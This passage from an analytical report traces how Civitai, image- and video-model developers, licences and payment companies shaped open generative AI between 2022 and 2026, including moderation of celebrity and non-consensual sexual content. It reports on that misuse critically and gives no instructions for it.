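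Maier also gave an interview to the journalist Sharon Goldman after a public relations firm approached her. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Goldman describes the company as "walking a fine line" between the promise of open-source AI and the problems of large-scale NSFW content. 404 Media criticised Goldman for agreeing to the interview.

Civitai had some ability to police models, so its tolerance of celebrity models was largely a policy decision. It adopted Thorn's principles for preventing child abuse material, and reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making such material and was removing between five and ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found tens of thousands of models of real adults, but none designed to produce photorealistic children. Civitai banned celebrity models in May 2025.

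### Why hosts find models hard to police

Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is harder to moderate than a photograph because it both contains material and works as a tool. Some models can reproduce pictures from their training data, so hosting one may amount to hosting the pictures. Models can also combine what they have learned to produce things that were not in the data. A moderator cannot see either kind of output by looking at a file of weights.

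A host can judge a model as a tool by its intended use, by how people have actually used it, or by the uses it makes possible. The description of an adapter trained on images of an actress may list fan art as its only intended use. To learn about actual use, the host would have to track what people do with the file on their own computers. If possible use were enough to ban a model, the host would have to remove nearly every capable checkpoint, since most can make a harmful picture of someone.

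Intended use takes the least work to check, but the check depends on what uploaders disclose. Civitai gave extra review to models depicting real people or minors only if someone had marked them as such, and Gorwa and Veale doubt that people making abuse material would do so. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees at the time, while its users uploaded tens of thousands of models.

Hosts often respond by making a model harder to use instead of removing it. In 2022, a user uploaded a text model trained on hateful posts from 4chan to Hugging Face, which had no rule covering it. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model available without the online demonstration, but staff later blocked it completely. Civitai similarly required visitors to log in to see NSFW material. Such obstacles deter casual users, but Gorwa and Veale point out that these measures have little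 effect once someone can download the file.

Gorwa and Veale suggest putting pressure on the companies a site depends on if the site itself refuses to act. OctoML's departure shows that this approach can work immediately, but it interrupted the generation of explicit images only until Civitai could find another supplier.

According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), hosts still relied mainly on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample images to learn what an adapter does. Researchers are now trying to determine this from the adapter's weights, so that hosts would not have to trust the label. One difficulty is that an adapter trained to draw a particular person also changes other parts of the picture, so a program that compares its output with the base model's has to identify which change was intended.

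## Licences and release terms under pressure from users, 2022 to 2026

Civitai's rules applied only on Civitai. A developer that wants to restrict what people do with a model on their own computers has to rely on the model's licence. Stable Diffusion's first licence forbade some uses but let anyone build on the model and sell the results. Several later licences for open image models were stricter. Users objected to some of the new terms and occasionally got them changed.

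### What Stable Diffusion's first licence allowed

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and M for model). It is a behavioural-use licence, which permits wide use and copying but lists forbidden uses. Researchers had developed the idea before Stable Diffusion had any users. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences as a legally enforceable way for developers to control how others reuse their systems. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, Stable Diffusion's developers adapted their terms from the licence for BLOOM, a language model.

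The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence lets people use, change and share Stable Diffusion for free, including for commercial purposes. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* explains that the images people generate are separate from the model, so an illustrator can sell a book cover made with Stable Diffusion without paying its developers. A company can also charge for an app built on the model.

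The licence lists forbidden uses in an appendix, which a user reposted as *"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license*. People may not use the model to break the law, exploit or harm children, spread false information to hurt others, or defame or harass anyone. A sexual deepfake made to humiliate someone could break several of these rules. But the list does not include pornography as such, so the licence never forbade much of the material that Stability AI later filtered out of Stable Diffusion 2's training data.

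Anyone who shares a fine-tuned model must pass on the original model's restrictions. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), a revised version that Stability AI later used for SDXL, kept this requirement. People can choose a different licence for their own version, but it must include at least the same restrictions. If one hobbyist trains Stable Diffusion on watercolours and another trains the resulting model on cats, the cat model still carries the original restrictions.

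The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* is a special edition of a licence for AI models, with a section of prohibited uses to make it compatible with Stable Diffusion's terms. The project warns that this section means the licence is not a free software licence, which would have to allow any use, and advises people not to choose it unless their model derives from Stable Diffusion. The project seems to have included the restrictions only because Stable Diffusion's licence required them.

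### Why the forbidden uses were hard to enforce

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) reported in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that no court had tested behavioural-use clauses by May 2025. They support licences with these clauses but found tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". A developer can search public sites for models that carry its licence, but it cannot see what people generate on their own computers. Even if the developer finds a forbidden picture, it may be unable to tell which model made it.

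A developer that does find an offender may gain little by suing. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, points out in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that the offender may have no money, so the developer could pay its lawyers and get only a promise to stop. He accepts that legal terms can be useful without always working, but complains that developers who choose OpenRAIL-M have not made clear how much they expect it to achieve.

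Companies have more to lose than anonymous hobbyists from breaking a licence. Belshaw's *Ethical (open) source (licenses)* quotes a researcher who had studied deepfake software and thought its anonymous users might ignore a ban on non-consensual pornography. The researcher agreed with Coraline Ada Ehmke, an advocate of ethical licences, that large technology companies and their lawyers "care very much about what a license says". On this view, the terms work better against businesses that want to build products on the model than against the people who had made most of the abusive pictures.

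The licence's permissions had a practical effect much sooner than its prohibitions, because users quoted the permissions to defend Runway during the dispute over version 1.5.

### How the terms spread and where people dropped them

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) counted model licences on Hugging Face. In September 2022, 209 models had RAIL licences, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24%, which made RAIL the second most common type after Apache, a traditional open-source licence.

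This growth is weak evidence of what users wanted. Text-to-image models were the most common kind with a behavioural-use licence, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Its licence required fine-tuners to pass on the restrictions, so each new fine-tune could add to the number of models with such licences even if its maker had no opinion about them. Four developers who had chosen these licences told the researchers why, and one described wanting to release work openly but worrying about how others would use it. Four interviews are few, but they suggest that the impulse to restrict use came from people releasing models.

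The share of models with RAIL licences then fell by half. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues found them on 12.1% of licensed models, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The number of models with RAIL licences still rose, to roughly 79,000 of almost 650,000, but the number with other licences grew faster. The two studies may have grouped licences differently, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

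Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models, each an original and a model derived from it. They found different licences in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. They then put the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of these changes. About 84% of the changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. The two CreativeML licences came fourth and fifth, while MIT and Apache 2.0, which have no list of forbidden uses, came ninth and thirteenth.

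A new label does not prove that someone broke the old licence, because OpenRAIL-M lets people change the licence if they keep its restrictions, which they could list in the model's description. Some of the changes were to a general "openrail" label. But someone who downloads a derivative and reads only its MIT label will probably think that no uses are forbidden.

Laufer and colleagues think the pattern shows that the attraction of openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness may also explain much of it. In the same study, descriptions of derived models were about half as long as those of the originals, and software had generated about 30% of them. People who leave the description to a program may not think much about the licence either. The study covers every kind of model on Hugging Face, including many language models, so image hobbyists may have behaved differently.

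Measured by downloads, however, licences that allow any use are losing share to those with acceptable use policies, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines these policies as a developer's rules for how people can or cannot use its model. Both trends can be real, because a few large developers can attach policies to very popular models while thousands of hobbyists choose looser terms for derivatives that few people download.

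### Stable Diffusion 3 and its two licences

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, and its licence caused trouble from the start. That same day, a staff member, roborovski, corrected the link to the licence on Hugging Face in *Update LICENSE link*, a small sign of haste.

Users also complained on Reddit about distorted bodies in the model's images, especially those of people lying on grass, according to The Decoder. Stability AI said its own tests had found the model better than SDXL in most cases, including at following prompts. It later acknowledged that users had quickly found serious problems, mainly with body poses and with words that appeared too rarely in the training data. Stable Diffusion 2 had also rendered bodies poorly after the company filtered its training data, but the company's explanation this time does not establish that filtering caused the problem.

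The argument soon turned to whether users needed Stability AI at all. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* declared that they did not. By the end of June, a new group, the Open Model Initiative, was planning to develop open models for generating media. But Diffusion Digest's *Open Model Initiative Takes Shape, PixArt Joins Forces with NVIDIA* (2024) reports that some users were already worried that the group's models would be censored.

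Stability AI replaced the licence on 5 July, according to Creators' AI. Stability AI's *License Update* admits that the original commercial terms "caused some confusion and concern". The new Community License made the model free for research and other non-commercial use, and for commercial use by people and businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million. The limit applies to total revenue, so a design studio that takes in $1.2 million a year needs a paid licence to use the model in its work, even if only $10,000 of that comes from pictures made with it.

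The company made two other promises that suggest what had worried users. It would not limit how many pictures people could make, and it would never ask them to delete their pictures or fine-tunes, even if they never paid, as long as they did not break the law or clearly violate its terms. The second promise was especially important to people who made fine-tunes, who could otherwise have had to destroy a model after weeks of work.

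### Users' complaints and Stability AI's finances

Stability AI badly needed money when it released Stable Diffusion 3. In the first quarter of 2024, it had revenue of less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. It also owed nearly $100 million to cloud-computing companies. Mostaque had resigned in March, and ABC News' *AI image-generator startup Stability AI looks for reshoot with new CEO* reported that the company had struggled to profit from the popularity of its open technology.

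These figures help explain why the company would ask more users to pay, but not why it then asked fewer. Stability AI (2024) announced money from new investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, on 25 June, ten days before it revised the licence. The Information called the deal a bailout. The money may have made it easier to forgo payments from small customers, or the new managers may have disliked the old terms for other reasons.

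Users' complaints are still the best explanation for what changed. They came first, and Stability AI said it was responding to them and named the terms it had revised. It had also responded to complaints when it loosened the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Users could keep using SDXL and version 1.5 as credible alternatives to the new model. The company also needed hobbyists, even those who never paid, to make adapters for the new model.

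The company's finances better explain why large businesses still had to pay. Small businesses were probably never going to bring in much money. In December 2024, Akkaraju said at an event run by Fortune (2024) that the company had no debt and was concentrating on licensing and on its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. He reported "triple digit growth" but would not disclose the revenue.

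Some users thought the company had conceded too little. It released Stable Diffusion 3.5 under the same Community License. JLouisBiz responded on the model's Hugging Face page with *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, which called it deceptive to describe such terms as following "open source" principles. The objection is sound by the usual definition, because an open-source licence cannot charge businesses whose revenue passes a threshold or forbid particular uses.

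### FLUX's free and non-commercial versions

Less than four weeks after the licence change, Black Forest Labs (2024) launched the first FLUX models. The company divided them into three tiers, which Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, called a potentially workable business model. The smallest and fastest, FLUX.1 [schnell], has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use it commercially. FLUX.1 [dev] has public weights but is only for non-commercial use. The company sells access to the [pro] models and keeps their weights private.

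The non-commercial licence did not stop people from building on [dev]. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, more models on Hugging Face derived from it than from any other model. Most hobbyists who train a LoRA do not plan to sell anything, so a ban on commercial use affects them little. The ban matters more to someone planning a new base model for others to use, and Chroma's maker chose the permissively licensed [schnell].

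In June 2025, Black Forest Labs tightened its non-commercial licence when it released an image-editing model, *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*. Users now had to filter for unlawful or infringing content, or review each picture before sharing it. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* impose the same duty on paying customers. According to documentation on NVIDIA's website, the code for the open Kontext model includes filters. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, by contrast, had been optional.

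A hobbyist can comply with the filtering clause in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* by looking at a picture before posting it, but a website that generates thousands of pictures an hour will in practice need a filter. Users who fail to filter when they should may have to cover the company's losses if someone sues it. This helps protect the company from the consequences of abuse that the clause cannot prevent.

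Dodome, in *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line*, noticed that the 2025 revision no longer included permission to sell pictures made with the model. The new text also excluded uses in which people were paid as a result of those pictures. This could have made the free tool unusable for an illustrator's paid work. Version 2.1 of the licence clearly allows commercial use of the pictures and exempts them from that exclusion. The company may have been correcting its own drafting mistake, so the later wording is only weak evidence that users' questions changed its mind.

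| Licence | Can a business use the model for free? | Sexual content | Duty to filter or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Yes | No general ban | No |
| Stability AI Community License, since July 2025 | Yes, with revenue up to $1 million | Bans depictions of sexual acts | None stated, but users may not bypass safeguards |
| FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 | Only for testing and non-commercial research | Bans unlawful content, including non-consensual intimate images | Yes |
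| Apache 2.0 | Yes | No restriction | No |

### Stability AI's ban on explicit content

The Community License had bound users to an acceptable use policy that Stability AI could revise. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 31 July 2025, prohibits content "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". It covers people who run the weights on their own computers under the company's newer licences. Unlike the FLUX licence, it forbids explicit pictures even if they are legal and show only fictional adults.

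Under the policy, violators can lose access to Stability AI's products and services, but this has little effect on someone who already has the files. The rules are easier to enforce against a site like Civitai because its models and pictures are public. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) acknowledged users' frustration but said the site had to comply. Civitai stopped offering the affected models in its image generator and removed pictures made with them that were rated R or higher. Uploaders had seven days to download their copies.

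Few users lost anything in the ban. Civitai removed fewer than 6,000 pictures from a site where Wagner and Cetinic had counted more than 40 million by the end of 2024. It also withdrew 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives from the generator, although people could still download them. Civitai said these had "historically seen very limited use". The figures suggest that the better licence of July 2024 had not won many of the site's users back to Stability AI's newer models, so the ban's small effect is poor evidence that users accepted it.

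The ban did not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or models derived from SDXL, such as Pony and Illustrious. Stability AI had released SDXL under a licence with its own list of forbidden uses, and the new policy covered only models under other licences. Users who had stayed with the older models because of their pictures and adapters also kept better legal terms. A developer has more control if it can revise its policy later than if it writes every forbidden use into the original licence.

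The ban may have had more to do with Stability AI's corporate customers than with its hobbyist users. By August 2026, Stability AI listed Electronic Arts, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group and the advertising company WPP among its partners. Such companies have obvious reasons to avoid a supplier associated with pornography. Stability AI may also have been responding to new laws, and it does not state in the policy which concern was decisive.

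### Distillation and weights made for fine-tuning

A licence can allow people to train a model that is still hard to train well. Developers often release a distilled model, which they have trained to imitate a slower model while using less computation. Black Forest Labs distilled both open versions of FLUX.1 and kept the base model behind its API, as its FLUX.1 code page shows.

An image model normally makes two estimates at each step, one for the user's prompt and one for an empty prompt, and combines them. Guidance distillation trains a faster model to produce the combined result in a single run, which roughly halves the work at each step. But because the faster model makes no separate estimate for an empty prompt, users cannot apply a negative prompt in the usual way, by putting it in place of the empty one.

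Step distillation trains the student to reach in one step roughly the point that the teacher reaches after several. If the teacher takes 48 steps and the student takes 4, each of the student's steps replaces 12 of the teacher's. With both kinds of distillation, the student runs its network 4 times per picture, compared with 96 times for the teacher.

Training a distilled model on new pictures can gradually undo the distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning corrects the network's estimates at individual noise levels but does nothing to preserve its ability to take large steps. After a hobbyist teaches the model a new character, it may need more steps again or make worse pictures, so people who make fine-tunes ask for undistilled weights, even though these are slower to use.

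In January 2026, Black Forest Labs published weights for two sizes of *FLUX.2 [klein]*, each in a distilled version and an undistilled "Base" version. The company recommends the Base versions for fine-tuning and LoRA training, and says they also produce more varied pictures. It says the larger Base model takes about 35 seconds to make a picture on a high-end home graphics card, compared with about 2 seconds for the distilled version.

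The release gave model makers a kind of weights that Black Forest Labs had withheld with FLUX.1, and the company's website advertises the models as "Built to fine-tune". This is good evidence that the company valued these users, but it does not show that their requests caused the change. The company was also competing with other open models, including Qwen's, and might have released the weights to keep up. It put the smaller models, with 4 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 but kept the 9-billion-parameter ones under its non-commercial licence. Anyone who wants to sell a product built on a fine-tune must start from a smaller model or buy a licence.

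## Open video models and the habits carried over from images, 2023 to 2026

When open video models arrived, hobbyists already had an interface, a way to make small adapters and a site for sharing them. They used all three for video once they could run the models at home. Developers then began to supply some of these things themselves. But Alibaba, whose Wan models became the most popular on Civitai, later stopped publishing the weights of its main Wan models.

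### Why video needs so much memory

If an image model draws a hundred pictures of a dog running, each picture can be convincing, but the dog's markings change from one to the next and the film flickers. A video model has to work on many frames together so that each frame depends on the others.

HunyuanVideo, which the Chinese company Tencent released in December 2024, makes clips of 129 frames, or about five seconds. According to Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* (2024), the model compresses a clip by a factor of 8 in height and width and 4 in time. A clip of 720 by 1280 pixels becomes a latent grid of 90 × 160 × 33, or 475,200 cells, which is 33 times as many as a single picture needs. Because the model compares every cell with every other, a clip requires 33², or 1,089, times as many comparisons as a picture.

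Tencent said such a clip needed at least 60 gigabytes of memory. Generating one took about 32 minutes on a single chip. The best home graphics cards had 24 gigabytes or slightly more.

### AnimateDiff and users' own image models

The first widely compatible video method added movement to image models that hobbyists had already made. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *AnimateDiff* that most video methods changed all of an image model's weights, which made them incompatible with users' fine-tunes. They instead kept the image model's weights fixed and trained a separate "motion module" on ordinary videos. Users could then insert the module into any fine-tune of the same base model.

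The image layers treat each frame as a separate picture. The motion module takes the features at one position in every frame and mixes them:

z_out = softmax(QKᵀ/√c) · V

Q, K and V are three versions of those features, each produced by learned weights, and *c* is the number of features at each position. QKᵀ scores how relevant each frame is to every other frame. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the module uses them to mix the content in V. The colour of the dog's ear in one frame can therefore influence its colour in the next. The module also receives each frame's place in the sequence because it could not otherwise determine the frames' order.

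Many clips in public video collections were blurred or watermarked, so Guo and colleagues trained a LoRA to absorb this look and removed the LoRA when generating. They also introduced MotionLoRA, which taught the module a camera movement from 20 to 50 clips in one or two hours. Each MotionLoRA took up about 30 megabytes, and users could combine several.

Two of the three researchers who developed ControlNet also worked on AnimateDiff, and the two systems can be used together. Guo and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion partly because it had "a well-developed community with many high-quality personalized" models, and they tested their method on models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Hobbyists' work gave the researchers a reason to build AnimateDiff and models to test it on, although hobbyists did not invent the method themselves.

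Stability AI took a different approach in *Stable Video Diffusion*, published in November 2023. *Enhanced Creativity and Ideation through Stable Video Synthesis* (2024) describes how the company added layers for time to an image model and trained the whole network. Training began with still images, continued with a large collection of low-resolution video and ended with a smaller, higher-quality one. Because training the whole network changed the image layers too, users could not simply swap in their favourite fine-tune. HunyuanVideo and Wan had different structures again, so image hobbyists could reuse their methods but not their old adapters.

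### How the models reached home computers

When Tencent released HunyuanVideo on 3 December 2024, it listed support for ComfyUI and for Diffusers, Hugging Face's programming library, as work still to do. A programmer known as Kijai seems to have published repackaged files for ComfyUI users at about the same time, judging by the file history of Kijai's *HunyuanVideo_comfy*. Tencent later credited Kijai's ComfyUI add-on in a list of community contributions.

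ComfyUI's own developers added built-in support for the Hunyuan video model 17 days after its release, according to Plushcap's *December 2024 Summaries* (2024). Eight days later, ComfyUI's *Running Hunyuan with 8GB VRAM and PixArt Model Support* announced that the model could run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, down from 32.

Part of the saving came from storing each weight less precisely. HunyuanVideo has about 13 billion weights, which take 26 gigabytes at two bytes each and 13 gigabytes at one byte each. Tencent published one-byte weights on 18 December and said they saved about 10 gigabytes in practice. ComfyUI's other technique, temporal tiling, expands the finished latent grid into video a few frames at a time, so the computer never processes the whole clip at once during that step.

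One user complained in a comment on ComfyUI's announcement that the program ran out of memory only at this last step, after a long wait. Tiling addressed that problem, although the comment is undated and may not have prompted the work. Running the model at home could still be slow. Another commenter spent 40 minutes making a 49-frame clip, about two seconds of video, on a powerful Mac.

Alibaba considered home users from the start. Its Wan 2.1 series, released on 25 February 2025, included a small model with 1.3 billion parameters that needed 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory. *Wan*, the company's technical report, describes this model as suited to ordinary graphics cards and says Alibaba published the series to help "the video generation community" grow. ComfyUI supported the series within three days, and its developers reported that a high-end home card could make a five-second, low-resolution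 clip in about four minutes. They also released smaller versions of the weights for people with less memory.

By August 2025, a Hacker News commenter was recommending a community version of Wan that ran in as little as 6 gigabytes, along with LoRAs that sped up generation. Alibaba's *Wan* (2025) records that ComfyUI and Diffusers supported Wan 2.2 on the day its weights were released that July.

| Model | Weights published | Built-in ComfyUI support |
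|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 3 December 2024 | After 17 days |
| Wan 2.1 | 25 February 2025 | Within 3 days |
| Wan 2.2 | 28 July 2025 | Same day |
| LTX-2 | 5 January 2026 | Same day |
| LTX-2.5 | 11 August 2026 | Same day |

Same-day support requires a model's developer and ComfyUI's programmers to work together before the release. ComfyUI began as one hobbyist's project, but developers had evidently come to see it as a necessary part of a launch. By then it was also a company with commercial interests. When it added LTX-2.5, it offered the downloadable model alongside paid versions that run on other companies' computers.

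Users also came to depend on ComfyUI for corrected files. In March 2025, Tencent replaced the weights of a model that animates still pictures, one day after releasing it, because the first version could change the identity of the person in the picture. A commenter on ComfyUI's *Hunyuan Image2Video Day 1 Support* asked ComfyUI to repackage the new weights, and it did.

### Training and sharing video adapters

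LoRAs for HunyuanVideo were in use by 20 December 2024, 17 days after the model's release, when MimicPC's *HunyuanVideo with LoRA* (2024) advertised them to customers who rented computing online. A month later, *Hunyuan video LoRA training study (Single image/style training)* (2025) described how a hobbyist trained one on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 in an hour and 37 minutes, using about 18 gigabytes of memory. The hobbyist had already trained LoRAs for LTX-Video, an open model from the software company Lightricks, and found that it generated clips faster, but leaned towards HunyuanVideo for other reasons.

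The first adapters for Wan 2.1 appeared about a day after its release, and they were pornographic. People who wanted this material were therefore among the model's earliest developers and users, as they had been with Stable Diffusion.

Civitai's first video model was apparently a commercial one, Haiper, according to the company announcement *AI Video Startup Haiper AI Redefines Generative AI in Under a Year*, published by EZ Newswire. Civitai later built a trainer for open models, and its *Wan video LoRA training* page lists both Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 at 3,000 Buzz, or about $3, per LoRA. Users supply a few short clips and receive a LoRA that works in Wan. The page still describes the service as a preview that may not always be available.

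The service runs on AI Toolkit, a program by the independent developer Ostris, who tries "to support all the latest models on consumer grade hardware". Civitai sold access to a tool that people could also run for free at home, much as it had done with image LoRAs. By August 2025, Ostris's sponsors included Replicate, Hugging Face and the investment firm a16z, so companies were also paying for some of the work that hobbyists relied on.

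### Sexual videos of people who had not agreed

Within about 24 hours of its release, Wan 2.1 was popular among people who make AI pornography, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. They had already shared dozens of short videos, and versions of Wan made for pornography appeared on Civitai within the same day or so. Members of a separate community that makes sexual media of real people without their consent, where HunyuanVideo was already popular, were also discussing the new model.

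Soon afterwards, 404 Media found a Telegram bot that used an open video model, released the month before, to make sexual videos of anyone whose picture a user supplied. The bot had gained more than 100,000 users in a few weeks, and Telegram removed it only after the article appeared. Most of its users presumably did not know how to run a video model, so downloads of the weights would greatly understate how many people could misuse the model.

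*Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*, a 2025 investigation by 404 Media, reports that people made most of these videos by misusing hosted services, which needed only a photograph and a prompt, rather than with open models. Hobbyists using open models followed more complicated methods, but they shared guides and adapters that made the work easier. Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told the outlet that video generators needed to screen prompts and finished videos. Only hosted services can enforce such screening.

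Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open models people used most for sexual videos. They searched Reddit, Civitai and a related site for ten popular model families, then divided each family's share of the NSFW results by its share of the ordinary results. A ratio above 1 means that the family appeared disproportionately often in NSFW results.

| Model | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and a related site | Videos on Civitai |
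|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people used all four disproportionately for NSFW content. The evidence is convincing for Wan but weak for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, each of which exceeded 1 in only one of three searches. Even Wan's figure for videos on Civitai is close to 1, because most people there used Wan for video of any kind. It accounted for 94% of the NSFW videos and 91% of the others. The searches counted pornography of every kind, so they don't measure how much of it showed real people.

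Alibaba reported that it had scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for NSFW content and filtered it, but gave no further details. Stability AI had at least published its filtering thresholds for Stable Diffusion 2. Kamachee and colleagues infer from Wan's popularity that Alibaba's filter was a poor safeguard. They may be right, but users made pornographic adapters so quickly that Wan's popularity could be due as much to these as to explicit material the filter missed.

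The researchers asked all ten developers about their safeguards. Nine, including Alibaba, did not reply. The makers of CogVideoX replied briefly that they had done some filtering and testing. None of the ten had reported testing what its model could do after users trained it further, although developers had known to expect this since Stable Diffusion.

None of the developers said that users had influenced their filtering decisions. Unlike the users who objected to Stable Diffusion 2, video hobbyists had no clearly stated policy to oppose, and most had little reason to object to models they could adapt so easily.

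### Which developers kept publishing weights

HunyuanVideo's first licence did not cover the European Union, Britain or South Korea, and it barred companies with 100 million or more monthly users, according to *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*. A commenter on ComfyUI's announcement pointed out the problem for Europeans. Wan 2.1 and 2.2 came out under Apache 2.0, which has no such limits. AI Central counts more than 30 million downloads of the two.

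Alibaba then kept the weights of Wan 2.5 private and sold access through an API and through subscriptions starting at $6.50 a month. More than 100 developers supported a GitHub request for the weights, but Alibaba did not publish them. It also kept versions 2.6 and 2.7 private, and on 6 August 2026 it opened a test version of Wan 3.0 on the same terms. Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) reports that a check of all 33 of the Wan team's public repositories two weeks later found no main model newer than Wan 2.2. Atlas Cloud sells access to both open and closed models, but anyone could repeat the check.

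Alibaba continued to publish more specialised models. Wan-Dancer, which makes people dance to music, came out under Apache 2.0 in July 2026. An open model for animating characters followed on 7 August, the day after the closed Wan 3.0. The company seems to have decided to charge for its best general model while giving hobbyists other models to build on. Alibaba may have come to see openness as useful because of hobbyists' adapters and millions of downloads, but these gave hobbyists no power to make the company continue it.

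Since nobody could download Wan 2.5, users could keep Wan 2.2 or try another developer's model. Tencent published HunyuanVideo 1.5 in late 2025, and it could run in about 14 gigabytes of graphics card memory if the computer moved some data elsewhere. But wanx-troopers' *Hunyuan* (2025), a set of notes by video hobbyists, records the answer "Not even close" to a question about whether HunyuanVideo 1.5 had any advantage over Wan 2.2. In August 2026, people were still downloading ComfyUI's version of Wan 2.1 about 2.5 million times a month. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a similarly long life, although in that case users had rejected an available successor.

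Lightricks, by contrast, offered LTX-2 as a paid service in October 2025 and promised to release the weights by the end of the year. It published them on 5 January 2026. Johnson's *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source* lists what came with them: a faster distilled version, a program for training LoRAs and several finished LoRAs to serve as templates. For HunyuanVideo, independent programmers had to provide much of this.

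Johnson also says that Lightricks hoped to benefit when people make adapters and tools for LTX-2, because "the model gets more useful for everyone". The same effect had kept users on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Lightricks made it part of its plan. Such statements are good publicity, but the company also spent money on a trainer that model makers needed. In August it released LTX-2.5, a 22-billion-parameter model that includes a base checkpoint intended for further training and can run on graphics cards with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

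Companies with less than $10 million in annual recurring revenue can use LTX-2 commercially for free, according to GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*. But transferring a fine-tune to somebody else may require a paid licence, according to the documentation for Lightricks' *LTX 2.5*. This condition could discourage the sharing that made earlier open models useful to hobbyists, depending on how Lightricks applies it.

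## Payment companies and new laws against community norms, 2025 and 2026

For more than two years, Civitai let users share models of celebrities and explicit pictures of fictional people, despite criticism from journalists, artists and some hobbyists. Between April 2025 and April 2026, it banned the models of real people and moved the explicit pictures to a separate site. Payment companies were the main reason for both changes. New laws in the United States and Britain also affected Civitai, but only the British law clearly changed what the company did.

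| Date | What happened at Civitai | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | It banned several kinds of content, including incest and self-harm | Payment companies |
| 22 May 2025 | It lost card payments, a day earlier than expected | Payment companies |
| 23 May 2025 | It banned all models and pictures of real people | Payment companies, with new laws as a further reason |
| 24 July 2025 | It blocked visitors from the United Kingdom | The Online Safety Act |
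| 13 October 2025 | It opened a separate safe-for-work site that took cards | Payment companies |
| April 2026 | It made civitai.com safe for work and moved explicit material to civitai.red | Probably payment companies |

### How card companies' rules reach a website

A website that takes cards usually contracts with a payment processor rather than directly with Visa or Mastercard. The processor works with a bank to collect money through the card networks, which can fine or cut off banks and processors that break their rules. A processor that lost its access could no longer serve any of its customers, so it has good reason to drop one risky site. The site then has to find another processor, which has to follow the same rules.

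Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks to ensure that adult sites check the age and identity of everyone who appears in uploaded material. The rule suits filmed performers but is hard to apply to AI-generated images, which may show a fictional woman with no identity to check or a real woman whose face someone copied, probably without her consent.

404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reports that the big payment companies have long used this power against sexual content and sex work, and were forcing more changes in 2025. Some processors specialise in businesses that others consider too risky, usually for a higher fee. Civitai hoped to find one that would accept it.

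In October 2025, Civitai said that payment processors had told it in January 2025 to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments (Civitai, 2025). It said that better moderation or a reduction in NSFW content would not be enough. About 80% of newly posted pictures were NSFW at the time by Wagner and Cetinic's broad definition, so Civitai would have had to remove most of what its users were posting.

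Civitai saw three other options and tried them all over the next nine months. It looked for a specialist processor and changed its rules to attract one. It accepted gift cards and cryptocurrency in place of card payments. It also built a second site without explicit material, where customers could pay by card. Civitai did not name the processors behind the ultimatum, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

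### The bans of April and May 2025

In April, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving urine, vomit or diapers. It also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. "Some things have to change in order to continue operating," the company told its users.

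These first rules were stricter about fictional fetishes than about copies of real people, which users could still download. This suggests that the main aim was to remove whatever a payment company would find most embarrassing, rather than to protect people from sexual deepfakes.

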